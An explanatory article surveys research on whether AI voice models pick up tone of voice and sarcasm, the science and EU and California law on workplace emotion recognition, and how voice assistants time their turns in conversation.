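Suppose a colleague sees a notice on her screen and says, "Great, another update." If she has been waiting for a fix, her voice might be bright and quick. If this is the third restart of the morning, she might drop her pitch and stretch out "great". The words are the same, so her listener has to judge what she means from her tone and whatever else they know about her morning. The tests below measure whether machines pick up the tone that human listeners hear, not whether that tone reveals what a person really feels.

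### What tone of voice consists of

In speech, the vocal folds in the throat open and close many times a second, at a rate called the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. It is often around 100 hertz (cycles per second) for men and 200 for women, and it rises and falls throughout a sentence. Intensity is the energy of the sound, which listeners hear as loudness. Duration is how long each sound or word lasts, and pauses vary in number, length and regularity. Voice quality depends on how the vocal folds vibrate. For example, a voice sounds creaky when they vibrate slowly and irregularly, and breathy when air leaks between them.

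Speakers usually change several of these at once. When Maria stresses "this" in "Not that one, this one", the word probably becomes higher, longer and louder. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the sound of sarcasm using 66 measurements of each recording: 20 of fundamental frequency, 17 of intensity, 15 of rhythm and timing, and 14 of voice quality.

Tone and words can be partly separated because most of the detail that distinguishes words lies at higher frequencies than pitch. Chen, Wei and colleagues removed everything above 300 hertz from speech recordings, which muffled the words but kept the melody and rhythm. A speech-recognition program got about 9% of the characters wrong in the full English recordings and 91% wrong in the filtered ones.

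### Why a system may lose the tone

An assistant that converts speech to text before processing it gives its language model the same words in both cases, "Great, another update", perhaps with an exclamation mark. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, measured this loss in simulated phone calls. The transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices on the line and 11 of 13 background sounds. Using a transcriber that tags emotion and sounds raised the pipeline's score by only 0.06 over plain transcripts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

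A model that takes in audio directly could avoid the problem, but it may still ignore the tone. Developers usually build such models by training a text-based large language model (LLM) further on recordings. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, suggest that this biases the models toward words. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ACR-Net*, blame training recordings in which tone and wording agree. If people who say happy things mostly sound happy, a model can get the right answer from the words and never learn to use the voice, a shortcut similar to the one in the gaze studies.

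### Setting the words against the voice

LISTEN, the test that Chen, Guo and colleagues published in October 2025, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion a speaker expresses. In some recordings, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In others, the words and tone either match or conflict, as in sarcastic lines from television shows. The last group contains only wordless sounds, such as laughs and sighs.

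The table shows how often four of the models chose the right emotion from the recording alone. The first row of figures is the score for always giving the most common answer.

| | Neutral words | Words match tone | Words conflict with tone | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 17% | 27% | 39% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 38% | 37% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 31% | 36% | 18% |
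| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29% | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 23% |

When the words were neutral, the models got some information from the tone, but they often answered "neutral" even when the speaker sounded clearly emotional. Adding a transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 42% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34% to 20%. The transcript contained no emotion and the recordings had not changed, so Qwen2.5-Omni apparently followed the written words instead of the tone.

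When words and tone conflicted, no model given only the recording did better than always choosing the most common answer would have. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 43% when it also had the transcript. The models mostly answered "ridicule" or, less often, "frustration", which suggests that they detected the conflict but could not identify which emotion the speaker was expressing. If a colleague were complaining about an update, "ridicule" would be a useful answer even if the official label was "anger".

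These scores are low, but the main results include no human score, so the gap between the models and people is unknown. Choosing one emotion from a long list is hard for people too. Also, only 381 of the questions use the conflicting recordings.

### What the models take for sarcasm

LISTEN suggests that models underuse tone. In August 2026, Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that models may also react to the wrong features of tone. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni on 1,202 English clips from sitcoms and 2,705 Mandarin clips from televised stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. They first used software to reduce audience laughter because it would have given away the joke.

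Each model judged the clips under five conditions:

- the transcript alone
- the full speech alone
- the filtered speech alone, with melody and rhythm but no recognisable words
- the transcript with the full speech
- the transcript with the filtered speech

Given only the filtered speech, Qwen3-Omni labelled almost nothing as sarcastic. People can recognise sarcasm from prosody, but the muffled sound may have contributed to the model's failure as much as the missing words did.

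Adding the full speech to the transcript raised the overall F1 score by 1.0 to 6.8 points. Qwen3-Omni missed less sarcasm, but it also raised more false alarms by calling sincere remarks sarcastic. In English, the share of clips with false alarms rose by 9.8 percentage points and the share with missed sarcasm fell by 7.5, so the model made slightly more mistakes in total. In Mandarin, false alarms rose by 8.6 points and missed sarcasm fell by 9.7. Audio therefore helped this model detect real sarcasm, although the paper's abstract says it brought no such improvement. Audio had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Omni's errors in English.

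The researchers then compared the sincere clips that the models had misclassified as sarcastic with those they had classified correctly. The misclassified clips had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses. These features are roughly typical of lively speech in general, and they don't mark sarcasm in either set of recordings.

| | English sitcoms | Mandarin stand-up |
|---|---|---|
| What sets sarcastic remarks apart | Louder peaks, more variation in loudness, lower pitch, longer duration | More total pausing, longer duration, more rises and falls in pitch, less regular rhythm |
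| What sets false alarms apart | Higher pitch peaks, wider pitch range, more pauses | Higher average pitch, pauses of uneven length, a longer longest pause |

In English, the pitch in the models' stereotype of sarcasm is the opposite of the actual pattern. In Mandarin, the models respond to the wrong aspects of pitch and pauses, though both do matter. Even the real markers are only tendencies in performed comedy, and studies of everyday English have conflicting results on whether sarcasm raises or lowers pitch.

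Chen, Wei and colleagues tested whether pitch and pauses caused the false alarms by changing only those two features in other sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8%, or about one and a half semitones, and lengthened existing pauses. The models then called 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips and 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, depending on the model and the condition. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni when it was given a transcript and filtered speech, a combination people would not use with an assistant. Making the opposite changes to clips that had caused false alarms corrected 30% to 56% of the errors.

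Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Adding full speech to the transcript raised its false-alarm rate by 13.2 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Mandarin. The changes to pitch and pauses, which were based on the Qwen models' errors, turned 5% to 17% of its correct judgements into false alarms.

The experiment gives good evidence that pitch and pauses affect the models' judgements, but weaker evidence that the models differ from people. In earlier experiments that the study cites, longer duration and altered pitch also made people rate speech as more sarcastic, so human listeners might have misjudged some of the altered clips too.

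### Replies that miss the tone

In conversation, an assistant's reply should fit the speaker's tone, though the assistant doesn't have to name it. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark of 1,001 spoken requests in English and Chinese, includes a task that tests this. A synthetic voice makes a remark with a particular emotion, attitude or sound, such as a laugh, and the system has to answer suitably. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares pairs of replies and picks the better one. These comparisons rank the systems but do not show how often a reply fits, so the researchers also checked the Chinese replies of one system, Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio, by hand.

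Of the model's 190 replies, 67 were judged to have failed. In 43.3% of the failures, or about 15% of all replies, the main reason was that the model overlooked the speaker's tone. When a speaker said in a sarcastic voice that someone's work was truly "perfect", the model took this as praise and said it was glad the speaker thought so.

The other failures had different causes, but some also involved tone. One speaker laughed while saying that a class monitor's speech was so funny it made their stomach hurt. The model replied that a good speech can leave a deep impression. The researchers classed this as misunderstanding the speaker's intent, but noted that the model had also overlooked the laughter. The words alone made it clear that the speech was funny, so detecting the laughter might not have fixed the reply.

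### Hearing the tone without using it

A voice system may detect a speaker's tone and still reply poorly. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (June 2026), Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou distinguished failures to detect tone from failures to act on it in four live voice systems. When a caller agreed in a mocking voice to volunteer for a food drive, all four systems signed the caller up in all five runs. They also ended calls with a crying person who insisted that nothing was wrong.

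When the researchers asked directly about the speaker's tone, however, GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably recognised the sarcasm, distress or fear. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did not, and called the sincere caller sarcastic more often than the mocking one. The five human listeners all heard the intended tones. Telling the systems to pay attention to the voice hardly changed how they responded to the sarcastic caller. It helped more when a frightened caller authorised a bank transfer, but only if the instruction also told them not to act on the words alone. The study used only one opening clip for each tone in each scenario, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

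Mangla's broader study from September 2026 covered 28 systems and 183 scenarios. The four leading systems, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Omni, recognised 77% of the cues after a correction for guessing, compared with 79% for about 20 volunteers. The cues included background sounds as well as tones. The close result calls for caution because an AI judge had approved most of the clips, and that judge agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips.

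In one of Mangla's calls, similar to the update example, a shop offers a warranty and the customer says "Oh absolutely, add that on" in a sarcastic voice. Thirteen systems, including all four leading ones, recognised the sarcasm when asked, but all thirteen still started the sign-up.

Part of the reason may be that nobody told the systems that tone should matter. The four leading systems did clearly better than a pipeline that read only the transcript when a scenario included instructions for responding to an emotional voice, but no better when it didn't. This suggests that a company using such a system should write down how it should respond differently to a sarcastic or hesitant "yes".

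Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested whether the correct tone could be read from a model's internal numbers just before it answered. They used recordings in which speakers say the same or nearly the same words in different ways, for example as a question or a statement. The tone could be read in eight of eleven combinations of model and task, but in seven of the eleven the model used the tone less than when the researchers described it in text. Shifting the internal numbers toward a tone pushed the answer the same way, so the information was there for the model to use. The exception was Phi-4, an open model that lost much of the emotional tone at an earlier stage.

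*Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that the audio component of every model tested strongly registered speaking style. Some models then judged tone mostly from the words, while others followed the sound, so two models can behave quite differently when given the same recording.

### One remark, four listeners

The studies suggest how different listeners would respond to "Great, another update". The table is an illustration, not a test result.

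| Listener | Bright, quick, high voice | Flat, slow, low voice |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | She is pleased | She is complaining |
| A system that transcribes first | One verdict, based on the wording | The same verdict |
| An audio model that follows the words | The same verdict as above | The same again, although it may recognise sarcasm if asked |
| An audio model that expects sarcasm to sound high and halting | Might suspect sarcasm, especially if she pauses | Might take her at her word |

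The system that transcribes first must get one of the two remarks wrong, because it interprets the words the same way whatever the tone. It might take "great" literally, or it might interpret "great, another" as annoyance because people often say it when they are annoyed. The last model uses her voice, but it could get both remarks wrong.

### Where audio helps, and how to train for it

Some models already get a lot of information from the sound of a recording. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) measured this in November 2026 by giving models either the original recording or a synthetic voice reading its transcript. Higher scores with the originals should come mostly from the speaker's voice and the background sound. On tasks about stress, intonation, pauses and similar patterns, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% with the original recordings, 26 points more than with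 the synthetic readings. On average, 19 open models scored 34% with the originals, only 3 points more than with the synthetic readings. Studies that test only small open models may therefore make current voice AI look worse than it is.

Live systems can also respond to some obvious changes in the voice. According to *InteractionBench* (November 2026), most of the systems tested answered whispered or shouted requests appropriately, though they rarely changed their own voice to match.

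Training can help the open models catch up. Using Gemma-4 12B's internal numbers, a simple classifier identified the higher-pitched of two voice segments 98% of the time, while the model itself was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier had an advantage because Peng, Nuchged and Yao trained it on this task and gave it the start time of each segment. They then trained small add-ons to the model, called adapters, on 219 hours of audio with questions about how the recordings sound. To protect the model's understanding of words, they also penalised it for changing its answers to questions about what people said.

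The trained Gemma model's score on stress, intonation and similar tasks rose from 35% to 66%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's rose from 34% to 78%, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Both trained models' scores on questions about the words changed by less than one point. However, the training questions had the same format as most of the test questions, so the improvement would probably be smaller in conversation.

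Other methods target attitude and emotion more directly. *SpeechSense* (2026) reports that training on examples in which the tone carries the meaning raised audio models' accuracy by up to 50 points. The best one reached 57%, compared with 27% for the best text-only model. Zhang, Shao and colleagues trained their model to represent tone and wording separately, so that the words would not override a conflicting tone. They report better accuracy whether or not the two conflicted. Chen, Wei and colleagues point to *EmotionThinker* (2026), which rewards a model for reasoning about prosody, and propose training on the same words spoken in different ways. Such training might weaken the stereotype of sarcasm as well as the preference for words over tone.

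It isn't clear how far these skills carry over to new situations. Peng, Nuchged and Yao also tested their trained models on seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, without having trained them on matching questions. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and fell by 4.1 points for Gemma. So a model can get much better at hearing which word a colleague stressed without getting better at telling whether she meant what she said.

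## Can a machine infer feelings from a face or voice, and may it do so at work?

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion to a person from face, voice or body data. Its makers usually say how accurate it is, but accuracy can mean different things. If Tom frowns while he adjusts the bicycle's gears, a program could correctly report that his eyebrows have moved down and together, that most people would describe his face as frustrated, or that he is frustrated.

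Each report needs a different kind of evidence. Anyone can check the eyebrows by measuring them in the picture, and can check the description by showing the picture to a group of people. To check whether Tom is frustrated, a researcher needs evidence about Tom himself, usually what he says he feels, perhaps supported by what has just happened to him and what he does next. This evidence is imperfect, because Tom may not have noticed his frustration or may not want to admit it.

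### What accuracy figures measure

According to EPIC (2024), an American privacy campaign group, these systems typically extract features from a recording, such as the position of the eyebrows, how wide the eyes are and whether the mouth is open. They then compare these features with those of training examples already labelled with emotions.

Tests of emotion-recognition software normally count how often its label matches the human one. A score of 90% therefore means that the software gave the same label as the human labellers for 90% of the pictures. It doesn't show how often the software correctly identified what the people in the pictures felt.

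The choice of pictures can also make the task easier than real life. For *The Complex Emotion Expression Database*, eight professional actors posed a range of emotions, and raters picked one of four labels for each photograph. The database includes only photographs for which at least half of the raters picked the label the actor intended. This suits researchers who need clear examples, but software that does well on these pictures has recognised expressions that people already agreed on, and the actors may not have felt the emotions they posed.

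### Does each emotion have its own face?

Software could safely infer anger from a face if people reliably made a certain face when angry and rarely made it otherwise. Basic emotion theory predicts roughly this kind of link between faces and feelings. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues showed photographs of posed faces to people in several countries, including an isolated community in Papua New Guinea, and asked them to match each face to an emotion. People agreed far more often than chance would predict. Ekman concluded that a few emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, evolved with their own facial expressions, although people can hide or fake them.

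The best-known challenge is a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked how often people make the expected face when they have an emotion (reliability) and how rarely they make it when they don't (specificity), and found the evidence weak on both counts. By Barrett's summary of the data, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and they often scowl when they are not, such as when concentrating. That is a serious problem at a workbench, where people concentrate much more often than they get angry.

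Actors don't follow the expected pattern closely either. Le Mau and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, studied photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Another group rated the photographs with and without the scenarios, and the scenario changed which emotions they saw in a face. Because the actors were posing, the study doesn't show what faces people make when they feel an emotion. Still, one might expect posing to exaggerate stereotypes, which makes the variety more striking.

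*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also challenges Ekman's evidence from other cultures. It reports two studies of the Hadza, a semi-nomadic people in northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that they read emotions from faces in a universal way. The results fit the idea that people learn from their culture what a facial movement means.

One reply from defenders of the link between faces and feelings is that the critics are in the minority. When Ekman surveyed emotion researchers in 2016, about 80% of those who answered thought the evidence supported universal signals in the face or voice. But that was three years before Barrett's review, and a survey of opinion can't settle the question.

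A better reply is to look for subtler patterns than one fixed face per emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, recorded across North America, Europe and Japan. A neural network measured 36 kinds of facial and head movement in each video, and the researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between emotional experiences. This evidence is more relevant than agreement with raters because the researchers compared expressions with what participants reported feeling. But a pattern that is clear across tens of thousands of videos can still be too weak to reveal what one person feels at one moment. The analysis also averaged the movements over each video, whereas an assistant would have to respond to a particular frown.

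Other researchers think it is better to start from appraisals, a person's judgements about what is happening, than from emotion words. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, set out the theory that separate appraisals produce separate parts of an expression. On this view, Tom's frown might show that something is in his way, whether or not he is angry about it. An assistant could do more with that information than with the word "anger". Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the debate as still open and argue for studying how the whole body moves over time and in context.

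Most of these researchers could probably agree that faces carry some information about feelings, and that a single face without context is poor evidence of a particular feeling. This is enough to favour the critics when it comes to products used to judge individual workers. Such products need results that hold for one person at one moment, and the defenders' results so far mostly describe averages.

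Large AI models that process pictures, sound and words together can solve part of this problem by using context that older software ignored. If Tom strips the thread of a bolt and then sighs, such a model can reasonably infer that he is probably frustrated. Much of that evidence comes from the bolt, however, and the model might do worse when nothing visible has gone wrong. Testing it against labels from human viewers, as the tests of tone mostly did, would again measure agreement with the viewers. Researchers would need reports from the workers themselves to find out whether context brings the model's inferences closer to what they feel.

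### Why most alarms can be wrong

A detector that is right about feelings most of the time can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose an assistant checks workers for frustration, and they are frustrated in 10% of the checks. The detector raises an alarm in 80% of those checks (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 80% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 checks, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones.

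| | Frustrated | Not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| No alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms are right, or about 31%. The detector makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but there are nine times as many chances to make one when people are not frustrated. In general, if workers are frustrated in a share *p* of the checks, the share of alarms that are right is:

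sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In the workplace example, the share of alarms that are right is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The detector gives the right answer in 80% of all checks, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 90%. Laboratory tests can hide how often the alarms would be wrong at work. If half the people in a test set are frustrated, 80% of the same detector's alarms will be right. Raising the detector's specificity to 95% would increase the share of correct alarms in the workplace example to about 64%.

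How much the 180 false alarms matter depends on what the system does in response. They are a nuisance if each one makes the assistant ask "Shall I go through that step again?", but more serious if each one adds a false note to an employee's personnel file.

These notes could also fall unevenly across groups of workers. If the detector's specificity were 70% for one group, that group would get 270 false alarms per 1,000 checks instead of 180. Some evidence suggests that commercial systems have treated groups differently. In 2018, Lauren Rhue compared the emotion scores that two face-analysis services gave to photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players with similar smiles, and Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Because nobody knew how the players felt, Rhue could not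 say how many scores were wrong. The services are also old by now, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its emotion feature, so newer models would need their own tests.

### How workers respond to being monitored

A 2022 meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found that electronic monitoring of employees was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11), and had almost no relationship with performance. These averages cover many kinds of monitoring, such as recording calls or counting keystrokes, so they are weak evidence about the effects of software that judges feelings.

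In a 2023 study, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers about emotion monitoring. The workers saw it as a deep violation of their privacy. Some expected to fake the emotions their employer wanted, partly to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is, but it would undermine both the workers and the software, which would mostly measure how well employees fake emotions.

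### The European ban

The European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work. Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act forbids companies to market, put into service or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions. The only exception is for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and binds both employers and their AI suppliers. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended law.

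The Act's explanation is close to the scientific criticism. It refers to "limited reliability" and "lack of specificity", the two tests in Barrett's review, and to differences between cultures and situations. It also says that workers and students have much less power than the institutions watching them, a reason that would still apply if the software worked perfectly.

Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its detailed *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they are the fullest official account of what the ban covers.

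The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which in this law means data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, gestures, heartbeat or typing rhythm. It therefore applies to software that detects anger from the way an employee types, but not to software that detects it from the words of a text. The guidelines count boredom and an "angry attitude" as emotions, so a supplier can't avoid the ban by using a different word. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a system that warns a tired driver is allowed.

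The guidelines also distinguish between seeing an expression and interpreting it, much like the difference between reporting Tom's lowered eyebrows and reporting his frustration. Concluding that someone is happy because they are smiling is emotion recognition, but just noting the smile is not. The same applies to a raised voice, a whisper or a hand movement.

Some of the European Commission's examples concern ordinary office and service work:

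- A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger.
- Software may not monitor the emotional tone of a team from the voices and faces in its video calls, even to prevent conflict.
- An employer may not use emotion recognition in job interviews or during a probationary period.
- Employees may use emotion recognition for their own training, provided that the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the employees' jobs.

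The exceptions are narrow. An employer may use the technology to help an autistic employee, for example, but not to look for burnout or to monitor general stress. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. The guidelines specifically bar employers from using a digital assistant to measure employees' boredom or anxiety unless a lapse would be dangerous, as it might be for someone working with hazardous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

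### Rules outside the ban, and enforcement

Emotion recognition remains legal in most other settings, such as shops and games. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use it have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this applies whether the system analyses people live or from recordings, but the organisation does not have to explain what the system is for. Fines for breaking this rule can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. Telling employees about a banned system does not make it legal, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in its *EU AI Act update*.

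The law also classes the remaining uses as high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It left the emotion ban in place.

In July 2026, the European Commission said that enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions would begin in August, with national authorities and two EU bodies sharing the work (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). No fine for emotion recognition at work seems to have become public by early December 2026, so it is still unclear how strictly the authorities will read the guidelines.

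California has since passed a similar law. On 30 September, its governor signed Assembly Bill 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), from the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, describes the law's targets as tools that measure whether an employee is concentrating, tired or stressed. If that is right, the law may restrict some fatigue monitoring that the EU allows, although it exempts some industries.

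### What an assistant may still do

An assistant that helps people with their work needs to notice when they are stuck. The EU guidelines allow many ways of doing this, provided that the assistant responds to what people do and does not try to infer how they feel. The table applies the guidelines to some possible assistants in an EU workplace. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply to all of these assistants.

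| What the assistant does | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Asks which part a worker wants after the worker's hand stops moving | Allowed, because it infers no emotion |
| Explains a step again after a worker types "this is driving me mad" | Allowed, because text is not biometric data |
| Slows down because a worker's voice sounds frustrated | Banned |
| Warns a driver who is falling asleep | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state |
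| Measures office workers' boredom | Banned |
| Offers help because a worker's face looks confused | Unclear |

Confusion is hard to classify because it is partly a feeling and partly a lack of information. The guidelines call for a wide reading of "emotions" and forbid schools to infer students' interest and attention, which suggests that confusion might count too. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) treat frustration and curiosity as emotions but don't settle whether confusion is one. They also classify a mood-tracking watch as an emotion recognition system even if only its wearer sees the results, so keeping the results private would not take an assistant outside the definition.

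The law's definition of emotion recognition also covers systems that infer "intentions", which raises a bigger difficulty. The ban mentions only emotions, but the European Commission says it should cover intentions as well. Read literally, that could prohibit a robot that predicts from Tom's reach which wrench he is about to pick up. None of the workplace examples in the Commission's guidelines resembles this, and it has little to do with the concerns about privacy and power behind the ban. A court would probably want a clearer reason to forbid such a robot, but a company that sells one can't be certain of that.

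Speech-to-speech models pose another problem because, as Peng and Nuchged showed, they can represent a speaker's tone internally even when nobody has asked them to name an emotion. The law defines emotion recognition by a system's purpose, which may protect an employer who uses a general voice assistant. But an instruction to "reassure employees who sound upset" would make the purpose much clearer and much harder to defend. Written instructions about tone can make an assistant more useful to customers, but an employer in the EU would need to be careful about applying them to staff.

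For most work, the assistant can avoid these questions by checking understanding. If Tom's hand hovers between two wrenches for several seconds, the assistant can say "The larger one" without knowing whether he is confused, bored or distracted. If it has misread the pause, he loses a second or two. It will miss some people this way, such as a worker who is upset but doesn't hesitate. A colleague might notice that, and in EU workplaces the law mostly leaves this to colleagues.

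## Can machines tell when to speak and when to stay silent?

An assistant that tells Tom "The larger one" while his hand hovers between two wrenches also has to speak at the right time. It talks over him if it speaks too early, and if it waits too long, he has already picked up the small one. Human partners rarely think about this timing, but it depends on skills that most voice assistants lack.

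### How people take turns

In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to questions in ten languages and found that the average gap between speakers was about a fifth of a second. Preparing even one word usually takes more than half a second, so listeners have to plan their answer while the other person is still talking. They use the grammar, meaning and melody of a sentence to predict where it will end, and sometimes start speaking before it does. *InteractionBench* notes that in TurnBench, a set of recorded conversations between voice actors, the next speaker began a median of 0.15 seconds before the previous one finished.

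The sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described the basic rules of turn-taking in conversation in 1974. The current speaker can choose the next one, for example by asking that person a question. Otherwise anyone else may start, and if nobody does, the current speaker may go on. Backchannels such as "mm-hm" don't count as turns.

Silence doesn't reliably show whose turn it is, because people also pause in the middle of their turns. Bastani and Modarressi (2026), in *People Making Conversation*, counted about 26,000 such pauses in 176 casual conversations, excluding those of 0.25 seconds or less. Half of the pauses they counted lasted at least 0.55 seconds, more than twice the usual gap between speakers.

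### Waiting for silence

Most voice assistants wait for silence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a chain of separate models for transcription, reply and speech. An endpointer starts such a chain. It checks the microphone for speech and treats the user's turn as finished after a set time without any.

Later systems such as OpenAI's GPT Realtime replaced the chain of separate models with a single speech-to-speech model but kept the endpointer. The model might be able to tell from the speaker's intonation that a sentence is unfinished, but the endpointer usually determines when the model's turn begins.

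Suppose the endpointer waits for *D* seconds of silence and the system then needs *P* seconds to produce its first word. When a speaker pauses for *L* seconds in the middle of a turn, one of three things happens:

- If *L* is less than *D*, the system stays silent.
- If *L* is between *D* and *D* + *P*, the system prepares a reply. Unless something cancels it, the reply comes out after the speaker has gone on.
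- If *L* is more than *D* + *P*, the reply starts during the pause.

A longer *D* makes the system less likely to interrupt, but slower to answer when the speaker has finished. No setting works well. With *D* at half a second, the system would react to more than half of the pauses in Bastani and Modarressi's conversations and still take more than twice as long to answer as people usually do.

### Listening and speaking at once

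A full-duplex model doesn't need an endpointer. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, processes the user's voice and its own as two simultaneous audio streams, along with a running text of its own speech. It produces one piece of text for every 80 milliseconds of audio, according to Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*. When it is silent, it produces a filler symbol instead of a word. It can therefore switch between speech and silence about 12 times a second, and it continues to receive the user's voice while it talks. PersonaPlex, from the chip company NVIDIA, works in a similar way and lets developers set the assistant's role and voice.

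A model that can produce silence as an output could in principle learn from training when silence is right. Results so far are uneven even in simple tests. *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026) reports simulated turn-taking tests on four sets of spoken questions and requests. PersonaPlex got the timing right 100% of the time on one set and 49% on another, and Moshi ranged from 37% to 85%. ELLSA 2, a newer model that also generates gestures and facial expressions, ranged from 88% to 99%. Casual talk, however, often lacks the clear end of a spoken quiz question.

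### Thinking Machines' interaction model

Moshi and PersonaPlex are small models that handle only sound and text. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers, presented a much larger model that also takes in video. The lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) argues that timing should be part of the model itself, because separate components such as endpointers will not improve as the model does. The lab also presents this approach as a way to keep people involved in the work.

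An ordinary chat model works through one long sequence in which the user's whole message comes before the whole reply. The interaction model also uses one sequence, but it alternates between short slices of input and output:

1. The system collects 200 milliseconds of whatever arrives: sound, video or text.
2. The model takes in this slice and generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech or silence.
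3. It takes in the next slice, including anything that happened while it was speaking, and generates the next piece of output.
4. If a request needs a web search or long reasoning, the model passes it to a second model that works in the background. Both have the same record of the conversation, and the first goes on listening and talking.
5. When the background model returns a result, the first model fits it into the conversation.

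Suppose Tom asks how tight the bolt on the derailleur should be. The model outputs silence while he speaks, which takes two seconds, or ten slices. It then says that it will look up the figure and hands the question to the background model. Meanwhile, the camera shows Tom reaching for the wrong wrench. The interaction model receives that video within a slice or two and can break off to correct him, whereas a turn-based model would receive nothing new until it finished its sentence or Tom interrupted it.

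The need to respond quickly limits the model's size. It has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, and the lab said in May that its larger models were still too slow for this kind of conversation. To save time, the model also processes sound and pictures with very little preparation. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* notes that this could make it worse at fine visual detail such as text. That might matter at a workbench, where wrench sizes are often stamped in small numbers.

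The lab compared its model with two rivals at their lowest reasoning settings. The last column shows scores on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, where higher is better.

| Model | Time to respond | Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' interaction model | 0.40 s | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0.57 s | 54.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.18 s | 46.8 |

*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes this benchmark as testing four events that can occur while the system is speaking: the user interrupts, the user gives a backchannel, someone else talks to the user, or there is speech in the background. It records whether the system responds to the new speech or resumes what it was saying. A system that stops at any sound would handle the interruption well and the other three cases badly, so the benchmark tests more than speed.

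The content of the new model's replies was less impressive. It scored 43.4% on Audio MultiChallenge, a test of intelligence and instruction following. It beat its rivals' fast versions but fell short of the 48.5% GPT-Realtime-2 reached at its highest reasoning setting.

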